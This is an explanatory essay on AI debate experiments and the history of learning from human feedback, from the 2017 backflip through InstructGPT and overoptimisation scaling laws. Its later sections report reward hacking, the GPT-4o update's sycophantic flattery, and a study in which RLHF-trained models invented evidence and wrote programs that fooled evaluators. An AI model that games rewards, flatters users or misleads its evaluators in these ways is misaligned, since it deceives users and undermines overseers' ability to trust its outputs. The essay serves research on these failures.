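Irving and colleagues thought the likely cause was the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Most of the strokes in a 5 overlap with those in an 8, so nearly everything the honest player can show also fits the false claim that the digit is an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is the empty space where its loops would close, and the rule kept that space hidden. The restaurant owner would likewise have missed the three-day gap in salting the ham if the cooks could show her only the days on which someone had salted it.

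The honest player's win rate therefore depends partly on what kinds of evidence the rules allow. It is not a general measure of how much harder lying is than telling the truth.

### The cat-or-dog game

For the cat-or-dog game, Irving and colleagues built a website where two players see a photograph and a third person judges which animal it shows. One player argues for the true animal and the other lies. Both can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each player may reveal one pixel of the photograph, and these pixels are the only evidence that cannot be false.

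Alice can establish many facts without using up the one pixel she may reveal. Suppose she says that a certain pixel is green. If this is false, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right.

In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cat, and Alice points out its green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the narrow rectangle she has drawn. Bob has to invent more details to fit his story, until the two disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal.

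The researchers played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" to players who knew what they were doing. They didn't report how many games they played or the win rate. According to the announcement, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, who had to work hard to make up a detailed false picture.

That difficulty may explain some of the honest players' success. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, note that a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player describes the photograph, while the liar has to invent a consistent one quickly. An AI system might be able to do this easily. Irving and Askell wrote that they could not tell whether the honest players' success was real or an artifact that would disappear with AI debaters.

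### Which features of the games favour honesty

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model based on the digit game. In the model, the world is a long list of features, like the pixels of an image, and the answer to each question depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature at a time. The judge starts with accurate odds for each possible world and updates them after each turn. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

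In this model, the debate reaches the true answer if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone, because the opponent then cannot hide the answer from the judge. If there is even one more relevant feature than a debater can reveal, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose two debaters argue over whether all twelve eggs in a box are fresh, with six turns each. All twelve are fresh, but the judge knows only that each egg is equally likely to be fresh or bad. The honest debater cracks six fresh eggs, while the liar just describes the box. The judge then puts the chance that the remaining six are all fresh at 1 in 64, and the liar wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a long argument and the other only has to avoid helping to make it.

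Debates can also fail in other ways. If the question is whether the number of fresh eggs is even, the judge can't tell the answer until the last egg has been checked. A liar can stall by raising a point that looks damaging and takes several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

The honest debater does better when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Each piece then shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. These shifts add up, so both debaters present their strongest points. The judge's error depends on the difference in total strength between the evidence that each side had no time to present.

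Debate can also get close to the truth early if there is a known limit on how much each feature matters. Kovařík and Carey worked out a case in which each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the possible answers differ by at most L, the error after N turns each is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. After nine turns each, the error is at most an eighth of L.

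The model also suggests that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap places, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. In the digit game without precommitment, the honest debater won more often when the liar moved first, by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. Precommitment shrank the gap to about three points in both cases, so the game was much more reliable by this test too.

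Two of the model's assumptions help explain what the digit game left out. Debaters in the model never lie about a feature, because the judge could check the claim and punish them. The judge also ignores that debaters choose their evidence strategically. The digit judge ignored this too, because it had learned only from random pixels. A person who knew that one player was lying might wonder why that player had shown only the bottom curve.

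The model also leaves out broad claims such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to further claims that the opponent can attack. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. In the digit game, the only commitment is the digit that a player names at the start. The cat-or-dog game involves many such commitments, but nobody measured how well it worked.

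### The researchers' doubts about harder questions

Irving and colleagues wrote that they had demonstrated "only a basic experiment" on digits. They also acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. The judge in the cat-or-dog game has no stake in the answer and will accept whatever the pixel shows, while the judge of a moral question may already be convinced of a wrong answer and reject sound arguments against it.

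Irving and Askell suspected that debate would lead a judge who can follow an argument and correct a bias to better answers, while a weaker judge would reward debaters for exploiting the bias. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and the two did not know whether people are above it.

Some questions also have no evidence as decisive as a pixel. Leike and colleagues called the digit results promising but asked whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when the judge cannot easily check the facts. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence, because a debate follows only one line of argument. A player can summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that this would give the right answer in general.

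"AI Safety via Debate" also raises concerns about training. Two honest players might lose the ability to expose lies, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. The paper concedes that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

"AI safety via debate" proposed testing debate on moral questions by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring whether the bias changes when a debate grows from one step to two or three.

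## Why were these tasks chosen, and what did people conclude from them?

Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Paul Christiano talked to thought that training AI systems on people's judgements was impractical because human time costs too much, and many alignment researchers agreed. Christiano, the lead author of the backflip paper, was more interested in what might go wrong once the method worked. People could misjudge the consequences of a system's actions, or a system could behave well in training and later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But few people wanted to discuss these problems, because they expected nobody to use the method.

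The backflip answered the objection that training with human feedback would require too much of it. OpenAI, in its announcement, and Leike and colleagues, in DeepMind's, both reported 900 pieces of feedback in the caption under the flipping robot.

### Why people gave the feedback

Christiano at first considered letting a program supply the feedback, which would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical number of answers. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

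Amodei's advice was meant to make the work more persuasive, but it also improved the evidence. An experiment that uses a program's answers can't show whether people's answers are good enough, since people make mistakes and disagree with each other. The published paper included both kinds of feedback, so readers could see how much performance dropped when people replaced the program. However, human answers are slow to collect, which may be why each human result came from a single run.

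Christiano also wanted the simple method in place because his more ambitious ideas, iterated amplification and debate, both involve learning from expensive feedback. He could not build either until that worked. He thought much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if human feedback turned out to be far too expensive. A result about cost could therefore change what researchers worked on, even if it provided no evidence about the harder problems.

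Amodei gave a more general argument for starting small. Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017) quotes him advising people worried about AI to "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today". He thought this sounded saner than warning of a problem that might arrive in 50 years.

Christiano cared less about the robot than about language models, which he considered the most important place to study alignment. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype using the language models of the time, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI completed its first project of this kind in 2019.

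### Why debate began with pictures

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 even more convinced that language was the right domain, but the debate experiments he published the next year used pictures. He and his colleagues explained that they eventually wanted debates in natural language, but that dialogue systems were still far from human performance and hard even to evaluate.

The researchers designed the digit game by taking the phrase "big picture" literally. Debate is meant for situations where the debaters see the big picture and the judge does not, so they gave the debaters an actual picture and hid it from the judge. The picture was simple enough that the players needed no words, and the game was small enough for a search program to play well without training.

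Irving and colleagues described the information gap as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They suggested that people could also play a text version, in which the judge cannot see a Wikipedia page and the debaters may reveal only one word of it.

### What the tasks had in common

OpenAI's announcement described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Two more criteria are easy to infer from the tasks, which were cheap to run and looked good on a screen. The digit game meets three of these four criteria.

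| Criterion | Backflip | Digit debate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge at a glance | Most people recognise a backflip | Anyone who sees the whole image can usually name the digit |
| Awkward to specify | The robot's standard score rewards something else | No, because every image comes with a correct label |
| Cheap to run | Less than an hour of one person's time | A standard image collection and a search program |
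| Good on a screen | A short video | An interactive figure showing each player's pixels |

The tasks were easy to judge partly because preference learning required it, but this also let readers check the results for themselves. A reader of the debate paper sees the whole digit and knows at once which player is lying. The judges that these methods will eventually need to help will find it much harder to check what they are told.

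The second criterion makes a result harder to measure. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method would be practically useful where no reward function exists, so the task that best matched its purpose produced no score. The labels on the handwritten digits allowed exact win rates, but people can read digits without a debate.

The visual appeal of the robot gymnasts lasted. The podcast page for Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, advertised ten "Hollywood-worthy stories" from the history of AI, including the gymnasts but not the paper's benchmark results.

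### What the researchers claimed

Christiano and colleagues wrote mostly about cost in their conclusion. They claimed to provide the first evidence that learning from human preferences could be scaled up economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, and called this a step towards practical applications. They added that further reductions in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as paying the people who gave it.

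Leike and colleagues were less satisfied in DeepMind's announcement, writing that a person might have to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before people could apply the method to real-world problems.

The two statements are compatible if they refer to different tasks. By the paper's cost estimate for an Atari game, even free feedback would have cut the total cost by only about 60 percent. But that estimate assumes a judge who earns the minimum wage and needs a few seconds per answer. If a doctor needed half an hour to compare two treatment plans, 5,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours, and computing would be a small part of the total cost.

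Irving and colleagues wrote that debate would need extensive testing and analysis before anyone could trust it, but they were more confident that it could produce superhuman performance. Their confidence came from the success of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, which learned by playing against itself. They regarded this self-play as a debate judged by the rules of Go. The comparison supports the claim about capability better than the one about honesty, because a game of Go is always scored correctly, which isn't true of a human judge's decisions.

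OpenAI researchers made a much larger claim for a general audience. In an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017), they asked how to create AI that poses no threat to humanity and answered, "By teaching it to work with humans." They then discussed their collaboration with DeepMind. The paper from that collaboration had shown that a certain kind of training was practical, but a reader of the essay could easily think it had shown how to avoid the threat.

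### How the press reported the backflip

The most careful coverage was The Verge's *This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety* (2017), which said that nobody was suggesting the method was a cure-all. It quoted Markus Wulfmeier, an Oxford robotics researcher who was not involved in the work, as saying that a programmer could define some simple tasks more quickly, but that the paper was "a small step in the right direction". The Register warned that tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback and could become expensive.

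Both outlets stressed the cost of human time, the objection the demonstration was designed to answer. Christiano's deeper worry was that people might give wrong answers on harder tasks, however many answers they gave. OpenAI's announcement raised this problem with its example of a robot that only appeared to grasp an object, but The Verge did not mention it.

Other outlets were more confident. Futurism's *Humans Teaching Robots* reported that the method "provides improved technical safety and control". According to Quartz's *The secret to training AI might be a well-timed pat on the back*, the work suggested that people may be the best shepherds for young AI systems. Quartz also said the robot was attempting a front flip.

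Inverse's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI working on new A.I. learning approach* made a more consequential mistake. It reported that the robot learned an elegant backflip from people in 45 minutes, compared with two hours for an awkward one using conventional reinforcement learning. The two hours were the time OpenAI's researchers spent writing a reward function. Inverse had presented a comparison of human effort as a comparison of training speed. Its readers would have concluded that robots learn faster from people, which OpenAI had not claimed.

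### From backflips to human values

Some readers soon considered applying the method to ethics. In November 2017, Jessica Yung gave a seminar at the University of Cambridge on the paper by Christiano and colleagues. In her abstract, she noted that the researchers had used the method only for physical behaviours, but added that "one can imagine that it could apply to learning moral values as well".

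Some years later, a newcomer to the field went further in an online discussion. Because the backflip had needed only 900 bits of human feedback (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer), the newcomer thought that if AI systems learn human values at all, they will do so through RLHF.

The small number of comparisons needed for the backflip is a good reason to think that human feedback can be an efficient way to teach, but it is a poor guide to how much feedback human values would need, because a backflip takes very little information to describe. OpenAI's hand-written reward for it fits into six lines of code, and nobody has a comparable program for fairness or kindness. We also can't infer from one simple behaviour how the number of comparisons grows with the complexity of the goal.

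Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book about the field, called the backflip a "very, very encouraging waypoint" in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. It showed that people could convey an aesthetic preference to a machine even when they could neither demonstrate it nor write it down. But he was wary about scaling it up. He imagined showing someone two simulated front pages of the New York Times from 2030 and asking which portrayed a happier world. That would be harder to judge than a backflip, which a person can check by looking, because a front page leaves out most of what determines whether a world is happy.

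Researchers also used the early results as evidence in technical arguments. In their 2018 paper on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues asked whether an agent would always find flaws in a learned reward to exploit, which they called possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They cited successes in Atari games and motor control, including those from 2017, as signs that such exploitation can be avoided in practice. They also reprinted contrary evidence from an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score rose while its true score fell sharply. The successes therefore supported the narrower conclusion that agents can avoid exploiting a reward model while people keep correcting it. Leike and colleagues warned that their research programme was not guaranteed to succeed.

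Leike and colleagues called the digit results promising, but they made more use of the theory behind debate. Their own proposal, recursive reward modelling, uses agents trained on easier tasks to help people judge the next agent. For example, one agent might summarise the plot of a novel written by another agent so that a person can assess it. To argue that this scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks, they borrowed Irving and colleagues' comparison with complexity theory, which does not depend on the digit results.

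### How much did the demonstrations change people's minds?

Statements like these record what people believed after seeing a demonstration, but usually not what they had believed before or what else they had read, so they cannot show how much the demonstrations alone changed anyone's mind.

One reader described a change of mind about the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but the backflip demonstration doesn't seem to have caused it. In notes from January 2021, the reader recalled first reacting with "Ugh" and skipping the paper, because relying on human feedback seemed a step backwards from systems that teach themselves. The reader later came to consider it "a big deal" after reading more widely about how hard it is to specify goals, the problem the paper addressed.

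Later successes may have mattered more to others. Leike, for example, has cited InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI trained with human feedback, as a reason for optimism. He accepted that the same techniques might not align a superintelligent system, but reasoned that success with today's systems should make everyone more optimistic, since failure should have made them more pessimistic. The argument is sound, but the gain in confidence may be small. If nearly everyone expected a method to work on current systems, they learn much less from its success than they would have learned from its failure.

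The effect on what people did is equally hard to isolate. Christiano believes the early research led AI companies to adopt RLHF sooner, but he thinks somebody would have developed it anyway. He named a team at OpenAI that he expected would have developed it or something equally good. A critic in the same online discussion argued that companies would have adopted RLHF by default, since their products would otherwise embarrass them. If so, the demonstrations may have affected when people accepted the method more than whether they did.

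Christiano also objected to treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. He wanted researchers to justify each project by explaining which important failure it would help fix.

### How the researchers' forecasts turned out

A few of the people involved made predictions that could later be checked. In June 2017, Leike told The Verge that the method already scaled from simulated robots to more complex Atari games, "which suggests that the system will scale further". This was a generous reading of the uneven Atari results, but the prediction came true. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that models trained with human feedback had become the default on its service for developers. Leike had suggested a different route, naming more varied 3D environments as the next test.

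People could also be too cautious. In the March 2021 interview, Robert Wiblin asked whether the method could teach an AI system what helpfulness is. He guessed that this might be impossible or need more data than anyone could collect. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its new models were much better than their predecessor, GPT-3, at following users' intentions. Following instructions is only part of being helpful, but models could learn it from an amount of feedback that a company could afford.

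Progress went in the direction Christiano expected, but more slowly. After the backflip, he intended to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. By his own estimate, both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from mid-2017, that moves the first to around the end of 2019 and the second to early 2021. These dates fit what happened. OpenAI completed its first language project in 2019, and by the time Christiano left at the start of 2021, his team had begun to study simple tasks in which people needed help from AI.

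His forecast for debate was much further off. He had expected debate, and methods that split a question into easier parts, to start giving interesting results with language models the size of Curie, a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family. He later judged that the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. He could not have learned this from the digit game, because its players were a search program and used no language.

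Christiano thought the most compelling argument against his early work was that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. By this argument, researchers could have waited for those models and worked in the meantime on approaches that did better at a small scale.

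## Did preference learning carry over to harder tasks?

Preference learning let people teach language models things that nobody knew how to specify, at a reasonable cost, as it had with the robot's backflip. But human approval became a much less reliable sign of success. The backflip that people approved of was a real one, whereas they may approve of a language model's answer even when it is wrong.

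Most of the measurements date from 2018 to 2022 and come from models far weaker than today's. They help trace how the method spread, but they provide little evidence about how well current models perform.

### Harder games, with an expert to copy

In 2017, preference learning did badly at some Atari games, partly because an agent exploring at random may never do anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had the agent first copy an expert's recorded games and then improve through preference learning.

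The researchers tested nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In seven of them, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat an agent that only copied an expert's recorded play. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration.

A program supplied most of the comparisons, as it had in much of the 2017 work. When contractors supplied them instead, the agent did better in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Training the reward model on these choices led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour indefinitely.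 Similar guidance had helped the four-legged robot Ant in 2017, but the benefit did not carry over to these games.

### From writing style to summaries

OpenAI's first completed language project used GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). In the first tasks, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the model had to continue a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and people picked the best of four continuations.

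People preferred text from models trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. For happiness, the researchers also trained a model using an automatic reward from a classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time. Human feedback had also produced a better-looking backflip than OpenAI's formula.

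Summarization was a harder task. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96 percent of the time and of news articles 84 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. People narrowly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the model's summaries.

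One advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model's summaries were accurate 26 times on Reddit and 29 times on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy alone does not explain why people preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The labellers, who were paid to compare the summaries, had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. They could also work quickly if they mainly checked for copying. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers had in mind.

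OpenAI addressed this problem in its next attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

Training on human preferences made up for a large difference in model size. People preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. These figures don't compare the two models directly. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.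 After that correction, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

The models had learned only from Reddit posts, yet they also summarised news articles well. However, Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to put the same effort into collecting excellent human-written summaries for a model to imitate, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from using comparisons and how much from using careful labellers.

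### Following instructions

OpenAI's customers were asking its models for more than summaries, including stories, advice, translations and computer code. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied preference learning to all of these tasks at once. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate, and then ranked the model's own answers to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced InstructGPT.

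Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT was trained on both example answers and rankings, so the comparison with GPT-3 combines their effects. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on example answers about 73 percent of the time, which is a better measure of what preference learning added.

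Other results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests, and it produced less toxic text only when told to be respectful. When told to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

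InstructGPT also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training. Such generalisation matters because nobody can supervise a model on everything it will be asked to do. The backflip experiment could not have shown it, since the robot had only one thing to learn. However, the researchers gave only a handful of examples from InstructGPT and did not measure how often it generalised in this way.

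### What it cost

The backflip's main message was that using human feedback need not take too many resources, and this held up well. For alignment, training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 originally. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

The number of comparisons rose from 900 for the backflip to 60,000 for the 2019 summaries and almost 65,000 in 2020, when the labelling took thousands of hours. For reward models that judge text, 900 might have been almost useless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

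The method remained affordable largely because the models became so expensive that tens of thousands of comparisons cost little relative to them. The models had also learned to write before receiving any feedback, so labellers only had to teach GPT-3 which of its existing abilities they wanted it to use, whereas the simulated robot Hopper had to learn to move from scratch. That advantage came from advances in language modelling that no one could have predicted from the 2017 experiments.

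### Why feedback no longer had to be continuous

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that an agent could go badly wrong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Later Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues supported this. They saw persistent reward hacking in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye when they froze the reward model, but they saw none in any game while feedback continued.

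The first language experiments had mixed results. For happy or vivid text, it made no difference whether people kept judging new samples during training or judged only the original model's samples. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continuous feedback. The introduction to Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives the split as 71 percent to 29, but its results table gives 64 to 36. The researchers also found continuous feedback hard to manage, because a bug anywhere could halt the whole process, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their answers.

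They recommended batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted them the following year, sending labellers a large set of comparisons, retraining the models on everything collected so far, and repeating the process. This partly reversed the 2017 finding. The researchers no longer needed a person to watch the training, but the reward model still learned from the newer models' mistakes because new comparisons arrived between rounds.

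Two differences from the robot probably made longer gaps safe. The language model could already write, so even the first batch contained reasonable summaries as well as bad ones. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting away from its starting point. For each summary, the reward was

reward = reward model's score − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are the chances that the model being trained and the starting model would each write that exact summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03. If training had made a summary a million times more likely, the logarithm would be 13.8 and the penalty about 0.41. The reward model's scores for the starting model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1, so the new summary would have to score about 0.41 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty.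 The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that people have judged.

### What happens when training pushes too hard

Training against an imperfect reward model improves a system at first, but too much of it can make the system worse, because the system can learn to score well without doing the task well. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation models to maximise the score of an early reward model, optimising some much more heavily than others. People liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavy training, even though the reward model predicted an improvement. Eventually, the summaries it scored highly tended to be the ones people disliked.

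Plotting such a curve precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised against each small model and measured how the gold score changed.

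They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method had moved the system from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is zero if two systems give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score changed by

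- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α measures how quickly the score improves at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. This β is unrelated to the one in the penalty.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, where it has risen by 2 × (1 − 0.5), or 1 point. Reaching that peak means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the system is worse than with no optimisation. Reaching d = 4 takes about 24 million answers, so best-of-n over-optimises slowly in this example.

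Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation, and more comparisons helped too. Increasing the size of the system being trained from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which it reached its peak, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

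In these experiments, the penalty for drifting had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, so it was less helpful than its purpose suggests. Retraining the reward model looked more promising. If the distance d is divided into k equal stages, with a new reward model at each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test, but the prediction is consistent with the experience that fresh comparisons prevent trouble.

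Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem.

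Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how many comparisons a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the average improvement over the starting system can be at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given question.

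The reasoning is similar to that for finding the best soup in town. M comparisons involve at most 2M soups, and nobody has any information about the others. As the number of random soups grows, the quality of the best one rises very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by less than 40 percent. Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) brings no benefit either, because further optimisation has no more information to use.

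Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. Developers can use the rule to estimate how far to optimise, but buying more comparisons is a slow way to improve a model.

In all these experiments except the 2020 summarization work, a model's scores defined which answers were better, so the gold model's scores could not be wrong. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, because real labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their example was OpenAI's 2017 robot gripper, which only appeared to grasp an object.

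### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief or praising a bad business plan. Preference learning can cause it even if the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, such a model will reward agreement.

InstructGPT hedged too much, a related but milder fault. The researchers suspected this was because they had instructed labellers to reward humility about uncertain things. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

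The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI later reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

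More ratings of the same kind would not have prevented this, because the ratings helped cause it. The trial had the same weakness, since it measured whether users liked the model.

It also matters whose preferences a model learns. One person taught Hopper to flip, and a backflip is easy to recognise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with a particular group of people for a particular use.

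### Can training make a model better at fooling people?

The GPT-4o update pleased people with flattering answers. Preference learning may also teach models to hide their mistakes, which would be more serious. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks for which they had the correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could also read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

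The researchers ran the first task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They did this because they had noticed that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

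| Task and source of reward | Change in people's approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

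People approved of the models more after RLHF, but the models were hardly more often correct. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to try. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the earlier failures.

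The dispute is about how flawed the training setup was. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post published for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, examined the code and found that the passages had been cut very short during training. In roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and could learn little except how to sound correct.

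The critics repeated one of the three experiments with the whole passage, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They concluded that missing information had caused all the reward hacking, but the model or prompt must also have mattered. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy fell back to near chance and the reward hacking did not return.

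The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. They still called the deception unintended, because they had not rewarded the models for deceiving people. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it.

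The reply justifies the experiment as a model of careless or hurried supervision, but not the paper's claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline. A developer who noticed that the model could not see most of the passage would normally fix the problem. However, the ICLR Blogposts critique did not repeat the tests on people, so the finding that people accepted more of these particular models' mistakes still stands. It also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. The critics consider the underlying risk real and note that optimising for users' feedback has already misled people in commercial products, but they doubt that the experiment shows how large the risk is when paid labellers provide the feedback.

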